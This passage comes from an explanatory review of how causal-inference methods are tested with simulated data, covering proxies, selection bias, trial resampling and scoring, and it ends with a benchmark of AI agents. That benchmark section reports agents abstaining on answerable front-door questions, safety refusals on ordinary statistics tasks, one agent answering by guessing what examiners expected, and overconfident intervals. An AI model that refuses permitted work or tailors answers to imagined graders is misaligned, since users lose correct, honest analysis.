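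The strong setting raises both coefficients at once, so it is unclear which of the two links makes the problem hard. The test also uses only proxies that fit their roles.

The team also ran a small physical test in a light tunnel, a computer-controlled box of lamps and sensors. One lamp's brightness was the hidden confounder, and switching on another lamp was the treatment. After each measurement, they recorded the sensor's reading with the treatment lamp off and then on, much like Holland's light switch, to obtain the true average effect. Methods that assume no hidden confounding did better overall than the proximal ones, including ProximalFM. Muller and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because the test had only twelve configurations of one device and ProximalFM is not designed to estimate overall averages.

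### When some proxies are invalid

*Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) tests what happens when the analyst does not know which proxies to trust. The simulator has a hidden severity U, a second hidden variable I that affects only the treatment, and five blocks of proxies. Blocks 1 to 3 are noisy measurements of U. Block 4 measures U − 3I, and block 5 contains I itself and a measurement of U. The true average effect is 1.

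Adjusting for every column fails badly here. In Jung's first set of runs, it gave average estimates between 0.55 and 0.73, because block 5 brings in I. The running example shows why adjusting for a variable that directly affects only the treatment can do harm. Suppose half the variance of e_T comes from how far a person lives from the training centre. Adding distance to the regression removes some of the variation in training that is unrelated to motivation, so motivation accounts for more of what is left, and the slope rises from 2 to 2.33.

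Jung's method, PROBE, sets aside one or more blocks and compresses the remaining columns into a short summary. If the summary captures everything about severity that influenced the treatment, a clean measurement in the blocks set aside should not help predict who received treatment. PROBE tries different divisions of the blocks, discards those that fail this check, and estimates the effect from each of the rest. It then returns the median of the largest group of estimates that agree.

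PROBE's average error was about 0.02 on simulated data, with 100 tables for each of three settings. Each table had 24,000 rows and between 8 and 1,312 columns. PROBE was given no information about which blocks were valid or which columns belonged together. Methods that require the proxies' roles as input were accurate when Jung gave them the right roles and much less accurate when the roles were wrong. On partly real data about twins, with gestational age as the hidden confounder, only a method with access to the hidden variable was more accurate than PROBE.

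The check can pass when the estimate is wrong, which only a simulation with known answers could reveal. Estimates were close to 1 with block 1 set aside, and the check failed every time with block 5 set aside. But with block 4 set aside, the check passed in 396 of 400 tables, even though the estimates were only about 0.65. The check can pass while treated people still have higher values of both U and I, because the two differences cancel out in U − 3I.

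PROBE avoids this error by majority vote. In Jung's design, eight ways of dividing the blocks pass the check, and all but one give the right answer. If more blocks had the same flaw as block 4, the wrong answer could become the majority.

Another of Jung's tests uses chest X-rays as the proxy, with a simulated treatment that leaves a mark on the image. When the mark was in one of five regions, PROBE found and excluded that region. Its average error was 0.14, compared with 0.27 for a neural network that used the whole image. When the mark was in all five, PROBE's error was 0.44 and the network's was 0.39.

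Neither Jung nor Muller and colleagues tested the other's method, and their simulations are difficult in different ways. Jung keeps the strength of confounding fixed in the main simulations and includes invalid proxies, while Muller and colleagues vary the strength and use only valid proxies. Their error figures also measure different things, because PROBE estimates one average effect and ProximalFM estimates how the effect varies between people.

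## Building selection bias into the data

To build selection bias into simulated data, a tester adds a variable S to the SCM, with its own equation. S is 1 for cases that enter the dataset and 0 for all others. The simulator generates complete cases, computes S, and releases only the rows where S = 1. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) presents this as a loop that runs until enough rows have been kept. If 1% of cases have S = 1, a dataset of 10,000 rows takes about a million draws. Some test generators still have no selection step.

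Cooper (2013), in *A Bayesian Method for Causal Modeling and Discovery Under Selection*, illustrates S with an imaginary town of seven people, three of whom have visited a fatigue clinic. An arrow runs from fatigue to S because fatigue brings people to the clinic. Selection can involve chance, and Cooper assumes that a fatigued person has a 90% chance of being in the clinic's files and anyone else has a 1% chance. S can take more than two values, as when some cases come from the fatigue clinic and others from a smoking clinic. It can also affect other variables. For example, smokers who attend a clinic may feel less tired because they are pleased to be doing something about their health.

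### How missing rows change the slope

Removing the hidden cause U from the running example shows what selection does by itself. The equations become T = e_T and Y = T + e_Y, so training is as good as randomised, and the regression slope in the full data is 1, the true effect. Now suppose the data come from a survey that only people with above-average earnings answer, so S = 1 when Y > 0. Among respondents, the slope is 0.53. People with little training appear in the data only if something else raised their earnings, so low training goes with high e_Y.

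Randomising the treatment prevents confounding but not this bias, because the selection happens after the treatment has affected the outcome. Some selection causes no bias. If only people with above-average training answered the survey, the file would again contain half the population, but the slope would still be 1.

With U back in the model, the slope is 2 in the full data and 1.35 among people with above-average earnings. The second figure is closer to the true effect only because confounding and selection bias the slope in opposite directions. To learn which bias a method can handle, a tester therefore has to simulate each one separately as well as both together.

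### Everyone or the selected cases

When an effect varies between people, the designer has to state which population's average effect counts as the true answer. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, imagine a government that subsidises exercise and measures heart health with a long online survey. Most respondents are well off and can already afford to exercise, so the subsidy does little for them. It may do much more for poorer people, who rarely respond. A government planning for the whole country needs the national average, but someone choosing a cancer drug needs its effect on people with cancer, even if it would do nothing for the general population.

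If the designer computes the true effect for the whole population, a method that correctly estimates the effect among respondents will appear to have failed. Its measured error will reflect the difference between the effects in the two groups.

The order of steps in the simulator's code also matters, even when the effect is the same for every person. In the running example with U included, suppose that only people with Y > 0 answer a survey. To find the effect on the respondents, the simulator should fix the list of people who answered, keep their noise values, and recompute their earnings at T = 1 and at T = 0, which gives a difference of 1. If the code instead sets T for the whole population and then applies the survey rule to each arm, the difference between the two means is only 0.42.

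The second calculation compares two different groups. At T = 0, half of the population has positive earnings and answers the survey, while at T = 1, 67% does. The additional respondents have less favourable noise values, which lowers the mean. Average earnings in the survey would be 0.42 higher if everyone had T = 1 than if everyone had T = 0, but this difference is not the effect of training on any fixed group of people.

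### Cars that failed to start

Chen and colleagues explain selection with a car that starts only if its battery and starter motor both work. Suppose each part fails independently in 10% of cars. Out of 1,000 cars, 810 will start, 90 will have only a bad battery, 90 will have only a bad starter, and 10 will have both faults. A mechanic sees only the 190 cars that fail to start.

In the whole fleet, the state of the battery is independent of the state of the starter. In the workshop, every car with a good battery has a bad starter, compared with only 10 of the 100 cars with a bad battery. The faults are therefore dependent among the workshop cars, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

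Selection changes the effect of a repair. If the mechanic fixes the battery in every car in the workshop, the 90 cars with only that fault will start, which is 47% of the 190. If the same repair were made across the whole fleet, 900 of the 1,000 cars would start, or 90%. A model of the fleet therefore gives the wrong answer for the workshop, even though it correctly describes how cars work.

Chen and colleagues define an operation that turns a model with selection into an ordinary SCM for the selected cases. It has three steps:

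1. Merge any noise terms that selection has made dependent. In this example, the noise for the battery and the noise for the starter become a single term with two parts.
2. Replace the distribution of the noise with its distribution among the selected cases. Here, the probabilities are 90/190 for a bad battery alone, 90/190 for a bad starter alone and 10/190 for both.
3. Remove the selection variable by substituting its equation wherever another equation uses it.

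The new model omits the earlier states of the battery and the starter, which the mechanic did not observe. It contains only their states in the workshop and whether the car starts there. It has no selection step, and it correctly predicts that 47% of the cars will start after a battery repair. Its causal graph has a two-headed arrow between the battery and the starter. Here the arrow results from selection, but the same arrow could represent a hidden common cause, such as a flood that damaged both parts, and the graph does not show which explanation is right.

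This ambiguity can be useful when nobody knows exactly how the selection worked. Chen and colleagues discuss records of COVID-19 patients in China and Italy, in which age and country are related. Neither causes the other, but the records include only people who were alive in early 2020 and had a registered infection, and both conditions may depend on age and country. A two-headed arrow between age and country covers all these possibilities without a separate model for each.

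### Variables that lose their causal meaning

In the new model, any variable that affects selection, directly or through other variables, loses its causal meaning. In the example, these variables are the states of the battery and the starter at the time of the first failure. The states of the two parts in the workshop keep their causal meaning, because a repair there cannot change which cars came in.

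Suppose someone had made sure every car had a good battery before the first attempt to start it. Only cars with a bad starter would then have failed, and 0% of them would start in the workshop. If the analyst keeps the earlier battery state in the new model and sets it to "good", the model gives 47% instead. This is a counterfactual result about the 190 cars that actually failed, 47% of which would have started if their batteries had been good.

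The two results for the training survey, 1 and 0.42, differ for the same reason. Training affects earnings, which determine who answers, so intervening on training changes the set of respondents. Chen and colleagues mark such variables as unavailable for intervention. They prove that, in general, no SCM without a selection step can give correct results for interventions on these variables.

### Bias from adjusting for a recorded variable

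A collider can cause bias even if it comes before the treatment and affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Suppose that the table records M, a person's involvement in a professional network before the training programme began. Sociability, A, leads people to join the network and to sign up for training. Family connections, B, lead people to join the network and also raise their earnings. The table does not include A or B. With independent standard normal noise, let

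T = A + e_T

M = A + B + e_M

Y = T + B + e_Y

The path T ← A → M ← B → Y looks like the letter M when drawn with the hidden causes at the top, so the resulting error is called M-bias. A and B are independent, and regressing Y on T gives the correct slope of 1. Adding M to the regression lowers the slope to 0.8. Among people equally involved in the network, the more sociable ones tend to take more training but have fewer family connections, and having fewer connections lowers their earnings. The same collider effect can make a feature that is unrelated to the target useful for prediction. Such a feature is called a suppressor.

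An analyst who adjusts for everything recorded before the treatment will make this mistake. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Local search for efficient causal effect estimation*, present a method that assumes all the recorded covariates precede the treatment but does not adjust for all of them. It uses independence tests to search for small sets of covariates that remove the confounding. They define a variable as a collider on a path if the edges on both sides have arrowheads pointing at it. Two-headed arrows count, so the definition also covers graphs with hidden variables. When A and B are hidden, the path becomes T ↔ M ↔ Y, and M is still a collider.

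Selecting on M causes a similar bias. If the data include only people with M > 0 and the regression omits M, the slope of Y on T is 0.88. Because the treatment does not affect M, the treatment keeps its causal meaning after the operation that Chen and colleagues define. The resulting graph has the arrows T → Y and T ↔ Y, like the graph of the running example with its hidden confounder. An analyst who has only T and Y therefore cannot tell from the graph whether the bias came from an unrecorded variable or from the exclusion of some people.

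### Turning a trial into observational data

Selection can also be a tool for making test data. A randomised trial provides real outcomes and an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but it has no confounding for a method to overcome. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, recommend creating confounding by dropping some of the rows. Researchers had used the idea occasionally for at least a decade. The procedure has three steps:

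1. Choose a covariate C that is related to the outcome, and assign each of its values a probability of treatment.
2. For each participant, flip a coin that comes up "treated" with the probability for that participant's value of C.
3. Keep the row if the coin matches the treatment that the participant actually received, and drop it otherwise.

In the remaining rows, C is related to both the treatment and the outcome, so it is a confounder. The tester runs the method on these rows and compares its estimate with the estimate from the full trial. Deleting the column for C makes C a hidden confounder.

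Gentzel and colleagues prove that if the trial has equal numbers of treated and untreated participants, the result is equivalent to a random half of an ideal dataset, in which researchers would observe both outcomes for every person and then use the coin to decide which to record. On average, the procedure keeps half of the rows, however strongly C influences the coin. For methods that accept weights, a tester can instead keep every row and weight it by the probability of a match.

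Resampling a trial cannot supply true individual effects, because the trial records only one outcome per person. The tester controls how C relates to the treatment but not how it relates to the outcome, so even a strongly biased coin causes little confounding if C barely affects the outcome. The comparison also assumes that the trial was properly randomised and that nobody dropped out.

### Trials with unequal groups

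Gentzel and colleagues add that the approach generally works even if the two groups differ in size, because this only amounts to changing the coin's probabilities. But Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) prove in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* that the approach can introduce selection bias. The coin is meant to change how the treatment depends on C, but with unequal groups it can also change how common each value of C is.

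In an example trial of 2,000 people, 30% receive the treatment. The treatment has an effect of 2 for the half of participants with C = 1 and no effect for the half with C = 0, so the true average effect is 1. The coin comes up "treated" with probability 0.8 when C = 1 and 0.2 when C = 0.

For someone with C = 1, the probability of a match is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. For someone with C = 0, it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. The resampled data therefore contain too few of the people who benefit. The table shows the expected numbers for this procedure and for an alternative from Keith and colleagues.

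| | Full trial | Kept by the coin flip | Kept by the rejection sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, treated | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| C = 1, untreated | 700 | 140 | 75 |
| C = 0, treated | 300 | 60 | 75 |
| C = 0, untreated | 700 | 560 | 300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Share with C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Average effect after adjusting for C | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |

A perfect method that adjusts for C will find effects of 2 and 0 in the two groups. Weighting these effects by the groups' shares of the resampled data gives 0.38 × 2 + 0.62 × 0 = 0.76. This is the correct average effect for the 1,000 people who remain, but the tester compares it with the trial's estimate of 1 and records an error of 0.24. More data would not reduce this error. If the treatment had the same effect in both groups, the change in their shares would not cause an error.

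The rejection sampler of Keith and colleagues keeps the shares as they were. The tester again chooses how likely treatment should be at each value of C, which is written P*(T | C). A row is then kept with probability

P*(T | C) / [M × P(T)]

Here P(T) is the share of trial participants who received the same treatment as this person, and M is the largest value of the ratio P*(T | C) / P(T). In the example, the ratio is largest for treated people with C = 1, at 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, so the sampler keeps all of them. It keeps 25% of treated people with C = 0, about 11% of untreated people with C = 1 and about 43% of untreated people with C = 0.

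Each value of C now loses the same proportion of its rows, so the adjusted effect is 1 again. Among people with C = 1, 300 out of 375 received the treatment, which is the intended 80%. The disadvantage in this example is that the dataset has 750 rows instead of 1,000.

The problem does not arise in a trial where half of the participants receive the treatment. The probability of a match is then 0.5 for both values of C (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 for one and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 for the other), so both procedures produce the same distribution. The rejection sampler also keeps more of the rows, 62.5% compared with 50%.

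Keith and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 1,000 random seeds per setting. They gave the estimator the correct covariates and the correct form of the outcome equation, so any large error had to come from the resampling.

| Simulated trial | Average error, coin flip | Average error, rejection sampler | 95% intervals containing the truth, coin flip | 95% intervals containing the truth, rejection sampler |
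|---|---|---|---|---|
| One covariate, 30% treated | 0.222 | 0.009 | 0% | 97% |
| One covariate, 50% treated | 0.009 | 0.007 | 98% | 98% |
| Five covariates, nonlinear | 0.252 | 0.012 | 0% | 98% |

In the nonlinear setting, the true effect was −0.26, so the error from the coin flip was almost as large as the effect itself.

### What resampled trials have found

Keith and colleagues also resampled a real experiment on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. The site had randomized the order of two buttons on a paper's page, and the outcome was whether the visitor clicked the button for an enhanced reader. The full experiment has about 70,000 observations. The team used 4,379 of them, from the pages of physics and medicine papers, and made the field of study the confounder. The methods under test were given the words in each paper's title and abstract instead of its field. A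 classifier could identify the field from those words almost perfectly.

The rejection sampler's guarantee holds for unlimited data. In a finite sample, randomly discarding rows can cause more error than the confounding does. The team therefore compared the error of an unadjusted estimate with the error after adjusting for the field itself. They chose treatment probabilities of 85% and 15% because the confounding then exceeded the sampling error most often. Even so, adjusting for the field left an average error of 12% of the trial's effect, compared with 21% without adjustment.

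Adjusting for the text sometimes made the estimate worse. Outcome regression, which predicts each visitor's click with and without the treatment, had an average error of 146% with linear models and 24% with decision trees. Weighting visitors based on their estimated probability of treatment gave errors of 47% and 14%, respectively. A tester who ran only the linear versions would have concluded that adjusting for text generally makes the estimate worse.

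Gentzel and colleagues compared seven methods on 37 datasets. The data came from trials, computer systems in which they could observe every outcome, scientific simulators, and real covariates combined with simulated outcomes. The methods performed about equally well on most datasets but differed much more on the ones with simulated outcomes. The team concludes that many modern methods are roughly equivalent on realistic tasks.

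The methods may instead have performed similarly because the resampled datasets were too easy, since only one covariate determined the coin's probabilities. Gentzel and colleagues repeated the test with two covariates and again found little difference between the methods, but they acknowledge that a more complicated rule might change the result. Keith and colleagues point out that simple methods often suffice with only a few covariates. The comparison therefore shows that the methods perform similarly under simple confounding, but not how they compare when the confounding involves many variables.

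### Selection by a fixed rule and by chance

In Qiu and colleagues' main simulation, selection happens in two stages. Each case has a covariate X, drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, and cases with a higher X are more likely to receive the treatment. There is no hidden confounding. Without noise, the outcome is 1 + 0.5X − 0.2X³ if untreated and 3 − 0.5X + 0.3X³ if treated. The treatment effect is therefore 2 − X + 0.5X³, which averages 2 across all cases because X and X³ both average zero.

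The first stage is deterministic and removes every untreated case in which X is at least 2 or at most −2. The second is probabilistic and is more likely to keep cases with high outcomes. The chance that a case stays in the data is 5% at Y = 0.5, 50% at Y = 1.5 and 95% at Y = 2.5. The average effect among the remaining cases is a little over 3, so the choice between the two targets matters here.

Qiu and colleagues aim to recover the effect for everyone. This is impossible without assumptions, because many different populations could have produced the same selected data. They show that it is possible if the outcomes belong to certain families of distributions. If an analyst knows that a curve is normal, for example, the visible part determines the rest. For probabilistic selection, their result also requires every case to have some fixed minimum chance of entering the data. Their simulation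 does not strictly meet this condition. Treated cases with X near −3 have outcomes around −3.6, and their chance of entering the data is less than one in a million.

Their two corrected methods estimate the distribution of outcomes and the selection probabilities together. One fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, and the other uses score matching, which fits the slope of the log density. The team generated 5,000 cases, about 3,000 of which remained after selection, and repeated each experiment five times. Overall, the corrected methods came closer to the true effect than methods that ignored selection. Polynomial regression also did fairly well, which is unsurprising because the true outcome curves are polynomials.

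A harder test replaced the polynomials with curves based on sines or logarithms. The table gives the average error for each, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Sine curves | Logarithmic curves |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by treatment probability, no correction for selection | 3.62 (0.08) | 4.34 (0.07) |
| Polynomial regression | 3.66 (0.15) | −2.58 (0.39) |
| Maximum likelihood with correction | 3.63 (1.76) | 1.66 (3.24) |
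| Score matching with correction | 1.28 (1.49) | 0.31 (3.47) |

Qiu and colleagues call their methods robust in this test, but the figures support a weaker claim. Score matching had the smallest average errors of the four methods. With sine curves, however, the corrected maximum-likelihood method did no better than ignoring selection. With logarithmic curves, the results of both corrected methods varied so much that a single estimate could be far off even when the average error was near zero.

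Qiu and colleagues also used 10,000 records from All of Us, a large American health database. They took type 2 diabetes as the treatment and body mass index as the covariate, and simulated the outcome so they would know the true effect. After selection, about 2,500 records remained. The corrected methods reduced the bias substantially but did not eliminate it. The researchers suspect that some bias remained because there were too few comparable cases, since some people had only about a 5% estimated probability of having diabetes.

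## Questions the observed data cannot settle

Many populations can produce the same data after selection. Hidden confounders cause a similar problem, because many causal models can generate the same observed data.

### One table, many effects

In the running example, T = U + e_T and Y = T + 2U + e_Y, and the effect of training on earnings is 1. In the rival model with no hidden cause, T is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and

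Y = 2T + n

where n is independent normal noise with variance 3. The effect of training is now 2.

T has variance 2 in both models, and the covariance of T and Y is 4 in both. Y also has the same variance in both. In the running example, Y = 3U + e_T + e_Y, so its variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. In the rival model, it is 4 × 2 + 3 = 11. Since all the variables are normal with mean 0, these three numbers determine the whole joint distribution of T and Y. No statistical test on these two columns can therefore tell the models apart, however many rows there are.

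Other effects fit the table just as well. Let T = (4/3)U + e₁ and Y = 3U + e₂, where e₁ has variance 2/9 and e₂ has variance 2. This model gives the same variances and covariance, but training has no effect. The effect could be any number b, as long as the noise terms of T and Y have a covariance of 4 − 2b.

A method's score therefore depends on which model the designer wrote. A plain regression estimates the effect of training as 2 in all three tables. Its error is 0 in the rival model, 1 in the running example and 2 in the model where training has no effect.

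Training a method on simulated tables does not remove this dependence. If the designer draws the running example and the rival model equally often, the answer with the smallest mean squared error is 1.5, which is wrong for both models. If nine tables in ten come from the running example, the best answer is 1.1. The method with the smallest error is therefore the one whose guess best matches the designer's mix of models.

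A randomised trial would settle the question, because the three models predict different mean earnings under do(T = 1). Even a trial may not be enough to answer counterfactual questions.

### One trial, opposite counterfactuals

Let V be an unrecorded fair coin flip, and let a separate coin flip decide who receives a treatment T. In the no-effect model, the outcome is Y = V. In the reversal model, Y = T XOR V, so Y is 1 if T and V differ and 0 if they match.

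In both models, Y is 1 for half of the treated people and half of the untreated people, so the ATE is 0. Forcing Y to a value leaves T unchanged in both. The models therefore give the same results for every possible experiment on T and Y.

For a person with T = 1 and Y = 1, the no-effect model implies V = 1, so Y would still have been 1 without the treatment. The reversal model implies V = 0, so Y would have been 0 without it. The treatment changes nobody's outcome in the no-effect model but everybody's in the reversal model, from 0 to 1 for half of them and from 1 to 0 for the rest.

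*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) points out that two models can disagree in this way even when they have the same equations. For example, each person could have two fair coin flips, N₀ and N₁, with Y equal to N₀ without the treatment and N₁ with it. This is the no-effect model if the two flips always match and the reversal model if they always differ. A trial reveals only one of the two flips for each person, so it cannot show how they are related.

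According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), every relation between such coins that fits the experimental results corresponds to some SCM. These SCMs all predict the same experimental results but can give different counterfactual answers. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information as the number of extra bits needed to specify the higher-level answers once the lower-level ones are known. If the no-effect model and the reversal model were the only candidates, one bit would be enough.

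Even a perfect trial cannot confirm individual counterfactual estimates. A simulator can score them, but only relative to its equations. For example, a method that always outputs "the treatment made no difference" is right in every case under the no-effect model and wrong in every case under the reversal model.

Recording V before the treatment would make it possible to distinguish the two models in the trial. Among people with V = 1, the treatment changes Y from 1 to 0 in the reversal model and does not change Y in the no-effect model. But most outcomes also depend on unmeasured influences.

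### How to score an answer

A tester can still score a point estimate by its distance from the simulator's answer and treat the error as a measure of robustness. Panayiotou and colleagues argue that tests restricted to identifiable questions are a poor guide to how a method will behave in practice, where its assumptions often fail. Point error also works for any method that returns a number, but a lucky guess gets a perfect score. They acknowledge that the error in such a test reflects extrapolation and the method's built-in preferences as well as sampling error. The error is informative only if the tester states how the models were chosen.

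Another option is to ask for bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the assumptions. Suppose half of the people in a dataset took a course, and 70% of them found a job, compared with 40% of the others. If everyone had taken the course, between 35% and 85% would have found a job, because we don't know how many of the half who did not take it would have found one if they had. If nobody had taken it, the figure would be between 20% and 70%. The effect is therefore between −35 and +65 percentage points.

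Correct bounds contain the true value whichever compatible model the designer wrote, so the designer's choice no longer decides the score. But the bounds may be too wide to use. In this example they do not show whether the course helps, and in the running example they extend from minus infinity to plus infinity. A tester also has to penalise wide bounds, or a method could succeed by always giving an enormous range.

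A sensitivity analysis reports how the answer changes with the assumed strength of the hidden confounding. If ρ is the correlation between the noise terms of T and Y, the effects that fit the running example's table are

effect = 2 − √1.5 × ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

The effect is 2 with no correlation, 1.29 with a correlation of 0.5, and 1 with the true correlation of about 0.63. It falls to zero at a correlation of about 0.85. A decision-maker can use these values to judge how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

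The table contains no information about the correlation ρ. An analyst who considers correlations from 0 to 0.5 plausible will report an effect between 1.29 and 2, which excludes the true effect of 1. Extending the correlations to 0.7 gives 0.80 to 2, which includes it. A tester could instead supply the true correlation and check that the method returns 1, but this tests only the calculation, not the analyst's judgement about ρ.

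Finally, a tester can give credit for declining to answer when the data do not determine the answer. This discourages invented numbers, but a refusal is less informative than bounds. A method that refused every question would also get full marks on the unidentifiable ones, so the test must include identifiable questions and penalise refusals on them.

The tester must also state what the method may assume. If the tester has ruled out hidden confounders, the method is wrong to refuse to answer from the table of T and Y.

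### Scenes with a hidden model

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) uses this last approach to test AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. Each test case, or scene, starts with a causal graph. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story about how they affect each other, and checks compare both with the graph. The simulator then adds equations and noise, and generates a table. The agent receives the story, the table and a question, but not the equations or the true answer.

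Software uses the graph to decide whether each causal question is identifiable. If it is not, the only correct response is to abstain. The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Some, such as whether an average effect is identifiable, can be answered from the story alone, while others require a number or a 95% interval.

Many scenes also have a measurement layer, in which the simulator replaces some of the table's variables with several noisy readings each. The true values appear only in a small set of calibration rows, which the agent can use to learn how the readings relate to the variable. In the running example, the table might contain several inaccurate records of each person's training, with the correct amount for only 4% of people. Motivation would not appear in any row.

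Each reading depends on only one variable, so the layer makes an effect harder to estimate without changing whether it is identifiable. In this respect the readings differ from proxies for a hidden confounder, which can make an effect identifiable. There are three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Variables replaced | Readings per variable | Share of rows with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1–3 | 2–10 | 15% |
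| Hard | 2–5 | 2–10 | 10% |
| Severe | 3–6, possibly including the outcome | 2–4 | 4% |

An agent that runs its regression on the calibration rows alone will underestimate the effect if the outcome is one of the replaced variables. The simulator chooses these rows to cover the full range of each variable, which reduces the correlations between the replaced variables to roughly a quarter to a third of their usual size.

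The team built two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on real studies and existing tests. The team set a quota for unidentifiable questions, because 99.6% of the cases in those sources were identifiable. The hard exam has 200 tasks, and most of those that require data use the hard or severe measurement level. Twelve agents took each exam three times.

### When agents abstain

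When asked to reconstruct the graph from the story, the agents did so perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, so their difficulty was not in understanding the stories. Three of the six failures were safety refusals by one model.

The table shows average pass rates, in percent, for questions graded as right or wrong. "Answerable" covers identifiable questions that the agent answered. "Abstention" covers every case in which the agent should have abstained or did abstain, so it counts both missed and unnecessary abstentions.

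| Agent | Realistic: answerable | Realistic: abstention | Realistic: all | Hard: answerable | Hard: abstention | Hard: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 77.9 | 99.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 81.4 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 63.5 | 72.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3 | 59.2 | 78.7 | 87.7 | 48.3 | 64.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.0 | 54.6 | 76.8 | 85.0 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
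| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0 | 48.0 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4 | 45.8 | 72.8 | 81.8 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 98.0 | 47.9 | 72.1 | 85.7 | 63.4 | 71.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5 | 52.1 | 68.6 | 87.1 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3 | 34.4 | 66.7 | 86.1 | 48.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 89.8 | 41.2 | 66.5 | 76.6 | 46.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.5 | 29.1 | 59.2 | 69.5 | 35.2 | 47.4 |

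Leban and colleagues conclude that models with nearly perfect scores on identifiable questions abstain on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. This fairly describes several agents on the realistic exam, with GPT-6 Astra as the clear exception. But that exam has only 16 questions that call for abstention. The hard exam has 56, and agents abstain on 35% to 99% of them. The two exams also contain different mixes of questions, so an agent's abstention rates on them are not directly comparable.

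Claude Fable 5.1's results are especially hard to compare because its safety refusals counted as failures on the realistic exam, but the team removed scenes that had triggered such refusals before creating the hard exam.

Single runs also overstate how reliable some agents are. On the hard exam, 22 questions asked for an average effect that was not identifiable. Gemma 4 26B abstained on 73% of these questions in at least one of three runs, but on only 18% in all three. GPT-6 Astra abstained on every question in all three runs.

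### Mistaking an instrument for an answer

One scene shows the most common error. A subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Nobody recorded subsoil permeability, which affects both irrigation and erosion. The question is which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. The correct answer is that this effect is not identifiable.

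The subsidy is an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment and has no other connection to the outcome. If the relationships were linear and irrigation had the same effect everywhere, an analyst could calculate that effect by dividing the covariance of subsidy and erosion by the covariance of subsidy and irrigation. But in the story, farmers irrigate only if the subsoil is permeable enough. Suppose half of the fields are impermeable and no subsidy would lead farmers to irrigate them. If irrigation would raise erosion by 5 on those fields and by 1 on the others, the average effect is 3, but an analyst can learn only the effect of 1 from the data.

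Seven of the twelve agents got this question wrong in all three runs. Only GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a linear relationship that the story does not mention. Kimi K2.6 recognized that the instrument might not identify the average effect, but gave the wrong answer because it guessed that the question came from a course whose examiners expected that answer. Across both exams, agents treated an unidentifiable quantity as identifiable 796 times, and 502 of those errors were in scenes built around an instrument.

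The opposite mistake is to assume that a hidden confounder always makes an effect unidentifiable. Suppose that training affects earnings only through a skill M:

T = U + e_T

M = T + e_M

Y = M + 2U + e_Y

Regressing Y on T still gives 2, but regressing M on T gives 1. Regressing Y on M and T gives a coefficient of 1 for M, because among people with the same training, differences in skill come only from e_M. Multiplying these two coefficients of 1 gives the true effect, 1. This is the front-door method, which doesn't require a record of U.

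Agents often abstained in front-door scenes when they should have answered. Pass rates on the hard exam's 30 front-door tasks averaged 41% and ranged from 4% for Gemma 4 26B to 87% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures exaggerate the problem because, on tasks that ask for a number, the grader counts a wrong abstention as a failure in the pass rate but scores numeric answers separately.

### Noisy measurements and narrow intervals

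The measurement layer affected numerical estimates much more than decisions about whether to answer. On the hard exam, the typical numerical error was five to fifteen times larger at the severe level than at the mild level. Pass rates changed by less than 20 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Because the levels contained different scenes, the team also gave two agents the same ten tasks with clean, mildly noisy and very noisy data. Both did worse on the noisiest version than on the clean one.

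Every effect in that smaller test was identifiable. Kimi K2.6 estimated all ten with clean data and with mild noise, but abstained on two when the data was noisiest. Those two effects were still identifiable because the graph had not changed, but the noise made them harder to estimate.

The agents were also overconfident. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but only 39% of the 2,231 intervals that agents gave for causal effects contained it. Coverage was 79% with clean data and 29% at the severe level. Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the misses as intervals centred close enough to the truth but too narrow. A typical one would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide.

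The definition of "close enough" is generous because it divides the error by 1 plus the size of the true effect. In one scene the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017. That estimate counts as acceptable, with a relative error of 0.09, although it misses most of the effect. Some of the misses that look like overconfidence are therefore also poor estimates.

Good decisions about when to abstain did not guarantee the best overall result. GPT-6 Astra had the highest combined score on the realistic exam but came fourth on the hard one, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mainly because of its intervals. When the team simulated redrawing the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's lead on the realistic exam held up, but the order of the agents in second to seventh place was not reliable.

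### Whose standard of identifiability

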